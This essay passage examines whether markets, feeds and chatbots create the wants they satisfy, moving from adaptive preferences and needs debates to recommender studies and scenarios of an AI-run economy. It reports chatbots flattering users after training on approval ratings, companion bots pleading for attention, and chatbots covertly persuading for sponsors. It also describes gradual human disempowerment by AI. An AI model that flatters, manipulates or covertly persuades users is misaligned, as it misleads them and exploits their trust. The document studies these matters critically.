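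Nussbaum thought that adapting one's wants to what is possible can be good. Someone who dreams of being a great opera singer and later settles for a choir is probably happier for it. To separate good adaptations from bad ones, she relied on a list of ten central capabilities, which include bodily health and control over one's surroundings. She argued that governments should make sure people have these capabilities but let each person decide whether to use them. This makes her approach less paternalistic, but it brings back an objective standard and the question of who writes the list.

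Other philosophers have objected that outsiders are too quick to see adaptation in lives they wouldn't choose. Uma Narayan (2002) wrote about women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and veiled in public. Many disliked parts of this and understood its drawbacks, but they also saw what they would lose by giving it up. An outsider could easily mistake their compromise for a distorted desire. Elizabeth Barnes (2009) made a related point about disabled people who say their lives go well. Anyone who dismisses what they say as adaptation has to assume that disability makes life worse, which is what they dispute.

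John Christman's version, which Aylsworth adopts, gives more weight to people's own reactions. Christman asks whether a person would have resisted the way a desire developed if she had paid attention to it at the time. Her reflection must be minimally rational, uninhibited and free of self-deception. If Fay would have objected on learning that the company timed its free spins for payday, her desire isn't autonomous by this test. Aylsworth thinks most manipulative advertising fails too, because few people would accept somebody else's profit as a good reason for altering their desires. That may overstate it, since many people know why a beer advertisement is funny and enjoy it anyway.

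A want can have an innocent history and still harm the person who has it. Suppose Fay's grandfather taught her to bet at the races, on afternoons she remembers fondly. She wouldn't have resisted learning this way, but she would be just as far behind with the rent. Conversely, a prisoner who takes up novels because there is nothing else to do may love them for life. So a suspicious history only gives us a reason to look more closely at whether the want serves the person. In Christman's version, Fay can do much of this herself, as long as somebody tells her how the company chose its offers.

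### When the standards disagree

If Fay is behind with the rent, believes she is due a win, wishes she could stop and resents the payday offers, her gambling is against her interests by all of these standards, so nobody has to choose between them. The independence claim is well supported in a case like this, because the company keeps earning money from a game that does her no good by any of the standards.

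The hardest case is the version of Fay who is behind with the rent but knows the odds, is glad to be a gambler and doesn't mind how the company found her. Her gambling is clearly against her interests only by the objective standard. It seems reasonable to believe that she is harming herself, given what losing her home would do to her. But an outside judge can be right about a person's interests and still have no right to overrule her, so paternalism needs a separate argument.

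Fay's friend can stop there, but governments have to decide what stakes to allow and whether companies may send free spins on payday, even though philosophers haven't agreed on what is good for Fay.

### Arguing about needs in public

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser shifted attention to how people argue about needs. In *Unruly Practices* (1989), she accepted that some needs are hard to dispute when stated in general terms, such as a homeless person's need for shelter in a cold climate. Disputes begin over what meeting that need requires, which might be a night in a hostel, a permanent home or a change in the housing market. *Needs* explains that the groups in such disputes have unequal resources for getting their description of a need accepted.

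Fraser was also wary of what happens after a group wins. Feminists turned domestic violence from a private misfortune into a political issue, and set up refuges where women helped one another. Public money brought in professional social workers, and the women often came to be treated as clients in need of therapy. Fraser called the agencies that do this the "juridical-administrative-therapeutic" state apparatus. They decide what people need by fixed criteria, and often treat a problem caused by society as a fault in the person who has it.

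People may similarly disagree about what Fay needs. The gambling company may say she needs tools to play responsibly, a clinic may say she needs treatment, and campaigners may say she needs a law against payday offers. Fay herself might say she needs a job with normal hours. Each description suggests a different remedy and a different person to pay for it. Fraser would judge the descriptions partly by how fairly and inclusively they were discussed, and partly by whether acting on them would disadvantage some groups.

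Robin Celikates, Rahel Jaeggi, Daniel Loick and Christian Schmidt, four philosophers in Germany, extended this approach in "11 Theses on Needs" (2023). According to Kuppe's *Wie die Milch ins Glas kommt* (2024), they argue that needs are extremely variable and never simply given. An undisputed list would have to be so general, with items such as air and a certain number of calories, that it would be useless for criticism. They conclude that a movement for change can't start from needs formed outside politics, and should instead make the forming of needs a political matter in which everyone takes part freely and as an equal.

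Kuppe objects that no such collective process exists. In a capitalist economy, production for profit determines which needs get met, so he thinks critics should focus on changing that and leave arguments about particular needs until no one goes without. He also insists that history and debate produce the ways of meeting basic needs, but not the needs themselves. *Politik der Bedürfnisse. Eine Replik* similarly objects to critical theorists who deny that needs have any basis in human nature. It argues that without such a basis, critics couldn't tell a real need from a sense of entitlement to waste resources.

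Schmidt defended the theses in *Right Here, Right Now* (2024), arguing that purchasing power ultimately decides whose needs get met. On this view, tenants who fight for affordable homes are already opposing capitalism, and they start from a need. This is a good answer to the charge that arguing about needs distracts from the economy, but housing is an unusually easy example because hardly anyone doubts that people need homes. Becker (2024), in *Unbegrenzte Bedürfnisse*, doubts that needs are much of a force for change in the digital age and thinks they now amount to a command to enjoy oneself without limit. That description seems to fit gambling apps better than tenants' campaigns for housing.

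Public argument doesn't fully escape Marcuse's circle either. People enter it with wants that advertisers and employers have helped to shape, and a gambling company can afford more lobbyists than Fay can. If only a debate between free and equal citizens counts, critics can dismiss any result they dislike by saying the citizens weren't free enough. But a public decision can at least be provisional. Parliament can ban payday offers, track arrears and complaints, and change the law if the ban does no good. That comes closer to MacIntyre's requirement that people stay open to correction.

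A fair debate can still end in a bad decision. Suppose a majority who have never enjoyed gambling vote to close a bingo hall where pensioners lose £5 a week and meet their friends. The pensioners know more than the majority about what the hall does for them. They can say so in an open debate and still lose the vote.

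## Do feeds and chatbots create the wants they satisfy?

The makers of Fay's gambling app had to guess when she was most likely to play, and payday was a good guess. A recommendation feed such as TikTok's makes guesses like this about every user, all day long, and uses each response to improve the next one. A soup maker that advertises on television in Denver, by contrast, shows everyone there the same film and then waits for the sales figures. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers set up TikTok accounts that searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it and then skipped everything off-topic. The feed quickly changed to match each of the three topics they tried.

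This speed could make a feed much better than television at finding what people already want, and also better at changing what they want.

### Two ways to raise a score

Each time Gita opens a video app, software estimates how likely she is to click on, finish or share each available video, and shows her the ones with the highest scores. The company records what she does and uses this to improve the estimates. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter did this in April 2023. Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of response to each tweet, including whether the user would linger on it for at least two minutes.

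Gita is equally likely to be in the mood for history, cookery or celebrity court cases. She watches a video for six minutes if it suits her mood and for one minute if it doesn't. If the app can't tell what mood she is in, a third of its videos suit her, and she watches a video for about 2.7 minutes on average (⅓ × 6 + ⅔ × 1).

The app can raise this figure by serving her existing tastes better. Her records show that she likes cookery before dinner and history at weekends, so it shows her more of each at those times. Now 60% of its videos suit her, and her average rises to 4 minutes.

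It can also raise the figure by changing her tastes. Suppose it shows her almost nothing but court cases for a month. She finds this tedious and watches only 2 minutes of each video, but by the end of the month she knows all the lawyers and wants to see what happens next. From then on, she is in the mood for court cases 90% of the time.

| | Videos that suit her mood | Minutes per video |
|---|---|---|
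| The app can't tell her mood | 33% | 2.7 |
| The app learns her habits | 60% | 4.0 |
| Her tastes narrow to court cases | 90% | 5.5 |

Over a year, including the tedious month, narrowing Gita's tastes produces an average of 5.2 minutes per video, while learning her habits produces 4. Software trained to maximise only the minutes from the next video would not put her through the tedious month. Software trained to maximise minutes over the whole year might, if its data included people who had reacted as she did. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it or even knowing about it.

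As with Ana's watch, we can't tell from the company's records whether Gita is better off. Ninety percent of the videos suit her new tastes, but only a third would suit her old ones. She may be as glad of courtroom drama as Crosland was of opera, or she may miss cookery.

Much of the evidence that people cite against feeds shows either that users click on things they say they don't value or that they spend longer on their phones than they would like. Both could be true of someone whose tastes have never changed.

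### What people click on and what they say they value

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's software would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Overall, users rated the tweets the software chose slightly higher than those in the plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the list's. The political tweets it chose were much angrier, and they made readers angrier too. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site when the software chose the tweets. So the common complaint that feeds show people things they don't want seems right about political tweets and, by a small margin,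 wrong about tweets in general.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what each user said they valued. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore doesn't guarantee a feed that is good for them or for others.

The audit covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether Twitter had changed anyone's preferences. Someone who has never wanted angry tweets, and still doesn't, may read one to the end when it appears.

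*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to engagement ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American election and had 9,386 participants, including a control group. For the others, a browser extension changed the feeds to favour posts that were constructive, informative or likely to appeal to both parties. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. But the study found no effect on wellbeing, whereas people should have become noticeably happier if engagement ranking had been making them miserable. Participants also reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which may have hidden a larger effect.

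### More than people would choose

The best evidence that people overuse these apps comes from an experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe in *Digital addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. The apps are therefore habit-forming, in the sense that using them less now leads people to use them less later.

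Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average they would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who could put the phone down whenever they wanted would have no reason to pay for this.

Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 for 13%. The sample wasn't representative, and the experiment predates the boom in short videos, so the figure today could be quite different.

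These people resemble the version of Fay who wishes she could stop, and they let critics judge feeds by users' own standards rather than an outsider's. But people can overuse a product and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, while they cite estimates that individual platforms give users benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. Those benefit estimates could be too high if many users are caught in the kind of collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found. Participants who cut their use reported only modest gains in wellbeing, mostly from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness or anxiety.

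Using the apps increases the desire to use them, which supports a limited version of the loop claim. According to the original 2022 paper, people seem to pay little attention to this habit formation when they decide how long to scroll. The experiment doesn't show how much of the habit comes from the ranking software, and people also overuse web browsers and struggle to limit how many biscuits they eat. In March 2026, the decision in K.G.M. v. Meta held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. A finding about design requires evidence of what the companies did, which an experiment on users can't provide.

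### Does the feed change people's tastes?

Much of the early support for the claim that feeds shape users' wants came from simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Software trained to maximise long-run engagement pushed nearly all of these users towards the same tastes. Software that considered only the next choice did so too, though less strongly. The researchers also estimated how preferences would have changed under a random feed, and found that penalising software for shifting preferences away from this path reduced the manipulation.

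Carroll and colleagues decided in advance how their artificial users would change, so the simulation shows what a recommender could gain if real people changed in the same way. They wrote that the real extent of such influence "has yet to be measured".

In an experiment reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), an Indian video app similar to TikTok replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept theirs. Over a month, the users given random posts spent 35% less time on the app. They saw 27% fewer posts attacking India's Muslim minority, but were 18% more likely to share each one they did see. Kalra concludes that people went looking for what they already liked. Those who had seen the most hateful posts before the change also spent more time on other apps. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between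 the two groups, and it was large enough to rule out a shift of five percentage points.

This is strong evidence that tastes persist after a personalised feed is removed. It's weaker evidence about where the tastes came from, because these people had already been using the personalised feed and may have acquired the tastes from it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment in which 4,965 American users were randomly assigned to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. People who switched the other way didn't change.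 The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching it off.

So an experiment that only takes a feed away can miss an effect the feed has already had. But the positive result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from ordinary users. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either group. An opinion about Ukraine is not a want either, although following a new account is a little closer to one.

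Other studies found smaller effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) describes four experiments that manipulated recommendations on a site resembling YouTube and found little effect on the political views of nearly 9,000 people. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of years of use. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) found that what people watched on YouTube mostly reflected their own preferences, and that the recommendations, if anything, made it more moderate.

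*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment with over 8.5 million people on Netflix. It compared subscribers whose recommendation software was frozen for 60 days with others who received every improvement. The improvements led people to watch more and shifted some viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. All the researchers worked at Netflix, but the company could easily check a result this large. The result counts against the idea that better software steers everyone towards the same few shows, but it doesn't rule out narrower tastes in individuals. If one person watched only court cases, another only cookery and a third only history, their combined viewing would still look varied.

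A short-video platform tried to get people to go to bed by showing them clips of celebrities urging them to rest. The clips ran between one and five in the morning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found that late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and that people kept using the app more for weeks afterwards. The paper's explanation is that some users had always liked celebrity videos, but the software had rarely shown them any and so had no record of this preference. The campaign supplied that record, and the feed then offered them more celebrity videos.

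By this account, the software found an existing want. A few nights of watching celebrities might also have given some viewers a new taste for them, and the platform's records would look similar. Either way, the users' interest in sleep had no influence on what happened next, because the software was counting minutes. That is good evidence for the independence claim in this case, even if the feed created no wants.

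These studies show that feeds strongly affect what people watch and for how long. They provide much less evidence that feeds change underlying tastes, at least among adults over a few weeks. A lasting change seems most likely in children who grow up with a feed, but no experiment has randomly assigned children to grow up with or without one.

### Chatbots and the thumbs-up

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots more likely to produce answers like those rated highly. Suppose Gita asks whether she was right to miss her sister's wedding after an argument. She may prefer to read that she was protecting her peace of mind than that she should ring her sister and apologise. If she gives the flattering answer a thumbs-up, and enough other people do the same, the chatbot will learn to flatter.

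OpenAI made roughly this mistake with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes had weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some of the company's experts had been uneasy about the chatbot's style, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

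The company could withdraw the update because users and journalists noticed it. Milder flattery is harder to notice and seems to be common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models of the time and found that they endorsed what users had done 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings, or on how often users came back, would make it more flattering.

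People liked praise long before chatbots, so training chatbots on approval exploits an existing taste, as food companies exploit the taste for sugar. It may also strengthen that taste, if people who get used to a chatbot's constant agreement become less willing to put up with their friends' criticism. The study makes this plausible but didn't follow people long enough to show it.

### Companions that create demand for themselves

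Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, come closer to creating the want they satisfy. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), people said they grew more attached to an AI partner because it was always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. Someone who finds friends tiring by comparison may see less of them and then need the companion more. But a person with nobody to talk to at three in the morning may be better off with the app.

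These apps can also produce messages asking people to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that a companion, unlike a favourite celebrity, can express needs to the user and appeal for care or more attention. Closing the app may then feel cruel, even to someone who would happily close a video app. The appeal costs the company almost nothing, and a company that measures success by time spent has a reason to keep it.

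Some experimental evidence suggests that a chatbot's manner affects how much people want AI companionship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking versions raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by about 5.8 percentage points. The effect was greatest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, so an app that seeks a relationship too strongly may put people off.

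This is better evidence of a created want than anything in the research on feeds, because the product itself raised people's desire for more of the same. But it concerns what people said they intended to do, and only correlations suggest that the process reinforces itself. People who felt distressed at parting from the AI also had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship, but this could be because lonely people tend to report both.

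### Advice with a sponsor

Television viewers know that a soup commercial is meant to sell soup. A chatbot presents its answers as help for the user, so a sales pitch hidden in them is harder to recognize, which is an advantage advertisers have rarely had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to recognize this in 2024, when he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling".

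OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Under the original rules, described in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*, labelled advertisements appeared below the answer for adults on the free and cheapest plans, but not in conversations about health or politics. OpenAI chose them by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to earlier advertisements, though users could turn this personalisation off. The company promised that advertisers would not influence the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*.

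By late August, ChatGPT's advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, the advertisements were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company was also testing advertisements that appear while people wait for an answer, Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*.

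OpenAI defends its advertisements by saying that people come to ChatGPT "with clear goals" and that advertisements help them find products that fit. Someone who asks for a recipe and sees an advertisement for a meal kit already wanted dinner. This is Rothbard's argument about the cleanser, and chatbots have made it much easier to find out what people already want.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what happens when a sponsor does influence the answers. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants which books they thought the system had promoted, and gave a score of zero to anyone who had noticed nothing.

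| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

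When a chatbot listed sponsored books first, people chose them little more often than they did on a search page. The rate nearly tripled when the chatbot argued for the books, and labelling them as sponsored hardly reduced it. Results were similar for all five models. ChatGPT's advertisements appear apart from the answer, which is much closer to listing sponsored books first than to arguing for them, so the experiment mainly shows how much depends on OpenAI keeping its promise.

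The effect is far larger than the 1% rise in sales that a typical brand gets from doubling its television advertising, but the two figures aren't really comparable, because participants were choosing a free book and had little reason to shop around. They had also come to choose a book anyway, so the chatbot changed which one they picked, as an advertisement might change which soup someone buys. The experiment doesn't show that it could make someone who dislikes reading want a novel.

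It's unclear whether the participants got a worse book. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot wasn't promoting them because they suited anybody. Yet when participants could swap their book for a dollar, those who had met the persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of "genuine conviction", which seems too strong because more than 60% of people in every group took the dollar. Most of them apparently didn't care much about any of the books.

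The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now gave it up. This second offer is close to Christman's test of how a desire developed. By that standard, most people who had wanted their book still did after learning how they had come to want it, but a minority objected.

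The experiment is more troubling for Hayek's defence of the consumer, which relied on buyers comparing rival offers. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare them gives up that protection. In Salvi and colleagues' data, the tactics most closely associated with success were adding warnings to the other books and describing them flatly, which a soup maker can't do to every other soup on the shelf.

Buyers can regain some protection. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models instructed to favour sponsors, and found that a short user request for a comparison table removed the bias in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The request takes a few seconds, but people have to suspect that they need it. Among those who used Salvi and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbot without a warning, fewer than one in four noticed any bias.

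## Could an economy grow without serving human wants?

Fay's gambling company can ignore her interests, but it still depends on her wanting to play. If she no longer wanted to, the company would lose the £500 a month it takes from her. Feeds and chatbots also need people who keep scrolling or asking questions. In its most extreme form, the independence claim describes an economy that doesn't depend on human wants at all, in which firms keep producing and growing whether or not anybody wants what they make.

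### The battery company

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex, the American blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy that grows without serving human wants, an idea he loosely credited to the philosopher Nick Land. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves people's lives, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a big yacht, and some of its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the money for some other reason.

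The company then replaces these people one by one. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, software runs the business, and an automated investment fund owns the shares. Finally the company replaces the mother too, by making batteries for the trucks that carry raw materials from place to place. If the same thing happened everywhere, the economy could open mines, build railways and report growth every year without anything it produced reaching a person. Alexander calls this economy "utterly pointless".

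A company saves money when it replaces a worker with a cheaper robot, but not when it loses a customer like the mother. Someone else has to start buying in her place, so the story is incomplete without an account of who pays for the trucks.

### Steel for robots

Alexander suggests a closed loop between two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. Each will sell its product for money, or for the other's product at a low enough price. They could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

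The loop can survive without outside money only if each robot yields at least as much steel as it takes to build. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build, lasts a year, and digs enough ore for 11 tonnes, after allowing for energy and everything else. Ten robots then produce enough steel for eleven, so the loop grows by 10% a year and can keep going without new investors. If each robot yielded only 9 tonnes, the loop would shrink by 10% a year unless outsiders kept putting money in. One objection to the ascended economy is that a sector serving only itself is a bubble, which bursts when investors notice, but this describes only the 9-tonne loop.

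The owner might still shut the loop down. Suppose Hugo owns both companies and wants to spend his money one day. Steel and robots are useless to him until he can exchange them for things he wants. If nobody outside the loop will ever buy any, he gains nothing by having more robots and has no reason to continue.

John Stuart Mill made a general version of this argument in the nineteenth century. He wrote that "to produce, implies that the producer desires to consume", since otherwise nobody would bother to work (quoted in New World Economics' *John Stuart Mill on Public Works Spending*). This is convincing about people, who generally find work tiring. But a robot can produce without wanting to consume, so Mill's argument applies only to its owner.

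Alexander answers his own scenario with a historical argument. The first companies could sell only to people. Later companies could sell to people or to those first companies, and so on, so every company should serve people directly or indirectly. Nobody has a reason to pay for a set of companies that sell only to each other. He adds, less confidently, that people should also be the ultimate shareholders, because a person must have made the first investment.

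This explains why companies start, but a company's origin doesn't determine whom it serves later, just as a want's origin doesn't determine its worth. Steel and robot makers that began by supplying car factories could lose that business and find that they can survive by selling to each other. Hugo would shut them down, but an automated fund instructed to maximise its assets might not.

Alexander allows some exceptions, such as a loop that could form by accident. He mentions two pricing programs that pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. So programs can react to each other with little input from buyers, but raising a price is much easier than running a mine.

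Small errors could also build up. If a hundred layers of suppliers separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer falls slightly short of what the next one needs, the mine may end up doing something nobody wants. If each layer meets 99% of the next one's needs and the losses compound, only about 37% of the customer's needs are met after a hundred layers (0.99^100). Alexander gives the real example of a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He isn't sure whose needs this would serve.

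Supply chains correct many errors, because a truck maker that gets bad batteries can change supplier. Errors last when customers can't detect them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that such errors could become common if AI agents do work that scores well on everything the buyer measures but isn't what the buyer intended. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Checking the work with another AI may not help if that AI tends to miss the same errors. The paper calls the result a "Hollow Economy", with high measured output but little benefit to anyone. People could still be paying for all of this output, so the scenario is closer to Galbraith's milder claim, that more output may leave them no better off, than to Alexander's robots.

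Finally, someone could deliberately give money to a non-human entity. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to fund mathematical research. He thinks such entities would influence the economy only in proportion to their money, perhaps 0.1% of the total, though that share could grow.

### From one per cent to half

Suppose a sector that serves people makes up 99% of output and grows by 2% a year. The other 1% is a sector like the robot loop, which reinvests everything in itself and grows by 10%. They become equal when:

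99 × 1.02^t = 1 × 1.10^t

t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.02) ≈ 61 years

The table sets total output at 100 in the first year.

| Year | Output for people | Output for the sector itself | The sector's share | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 2.1% |
| 30 | 179 | 17 | 9% | 2.7% |
| 61 | 331 | 335 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 717 | 13,781 | 95% | 9.6% |

Nobody's wants have changed in this example, and nobody has to be poorer. After 61 years, the sector that serves people produces more than three times its initial output. But total growth has become a poor guide to how people are doing, because it has risen to 6% while output for people still grows by only 2%.

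The result depends on Hugo, who owns the fast sector, reinvesting all its returns every year for 61 years. If he spent enough of them that the sector grew by only 2% a year, its share would stay at 1%. The result also requires that he live that long or leave the companies to someone equally thrifty, and that no government tax the robots to pay for things people want.

If the owner is a person, the sector isn't fully independent of human wants. Hugo may be saving for old age, in which case the robots indirectly help provide for it. Or he may simply like owning more robots, in which case a growing share of the economy serves one man's unusual want. The sector would serve no human want only if its owner were not a person, or if people had lost control of what they own.

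People like Hugo exist. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell argued that people who never tire of accumulating wealth will save the most and could eventually own most of it. This hasn't happened yet, he said, partly because they die and their heirs squander the money or their foundations spend it. Patel and Trammell thought that much longer lives, or trusts that kept to the founder's aims, could weaken this check.

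The steady 10% growth is also doubtful. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that capital can push labour's share of income towards zero only if returns stay high enough indefinitely, however much capital accumulates. Returns could fall because land or energy runs short, or because rapid progress makes existing machines obsolete. If the fast sector slowed to 2% growth after 30 years, its share would stay at 9%.

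Even a huge number of robots might not be worth much. Trammell noted that the price of robots could fall faster than their number rises. In the example, if robots became 7.3% cheaper each year relative to consumer goods, the sector would remain 1% of the economy in money terms. Patel cited research suggesting that computing has shrunk as a share of the economy even as the number of transistors rose at least a trillionfold. But renting an Nvidia H100, a chip used to run AI, now costs more than it did three years ago. Patel thinks this is because better AI models have made computing more valuable.

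### Workers and customers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies serve people partly because they depend on people's labour and spending. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because she has earned money by doing useful work herself. People can also strike or boycott a company, but these threats work only while companies need their labour or money.

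If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people, most people lose their main source of income. Competition also pushes companies to let AI choose investments and suppliers, because those that wait for human approval fall behind. Companies will then increasingly sell to whoever still has money, and fewer of those buyers will be ordinary households.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of this, "relative disempowerment", in which people remain well off but command a shrinking share of the economy, as in the table. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford basic goods because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, even though entertainment might be almost free. The milder version could lead to the worse one because both sectors need electricity, and by year 100 the sector that serves itself is 19 times as large as the one that serves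 people. Competition for electricity would benefit people who own power stations, but not those who only pay electricity bills.

Kulveit and colleagues count an economy as serving people if it gives them what they want, whether or not it is good for them. Fay's gambling app would therefore count as serving people. Marcuse worried that society implanted wants in people to keep them content, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies may no longer have any reason to respond to what people want.

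Some economists agree that wages could shrink as a share of total income. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, and finds that labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. Workers in the model still earn wages, which settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

The researcher Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will still own the capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to capital owners, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would lead to AIs owning businesses, since an owner can let an AI run a company unsupervised and still keep the profits.

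Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated. But he guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI reliably does what people intend, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend.

This is a strong reply to the claim that an economy would stop serving human wants altogether, but it doesn't show that the economy would serve most people's wants. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare American inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If wages shrank to almost nothing and nobody redistributed the profits, the economy would mostly serve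 the wants of large shareholders.

It's also uncertain whether owners would keep their position. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared them with the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. So owning the old economy doesn't guarantee a share of the new one. But the new wealth went to factory owners and bankers, who also had human wants, so the comparison doesn't show that wealth could pass out of human hands.

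For that to happen, AI systems would need to own property or control it in practice. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Jan Kulveit objects that economists usually take property rights for granted, although these often amount to database entries that a state is willing to enforce. He adds that if AIs owned capital and spent it on their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption. The economy would then have final consumers again, though they would be AIs rather than people.

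Growiec and colleagues describe how this could happen even if AI respected human property. People and AI would both build up capital, but the AI part of the economy would grow faster, so the human share would gradually vanish. The arithmetic is the same as in the 61-year example, except that the owner never retires. This outcome also depends on the fast growth continuing, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

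### What would richer people buy?

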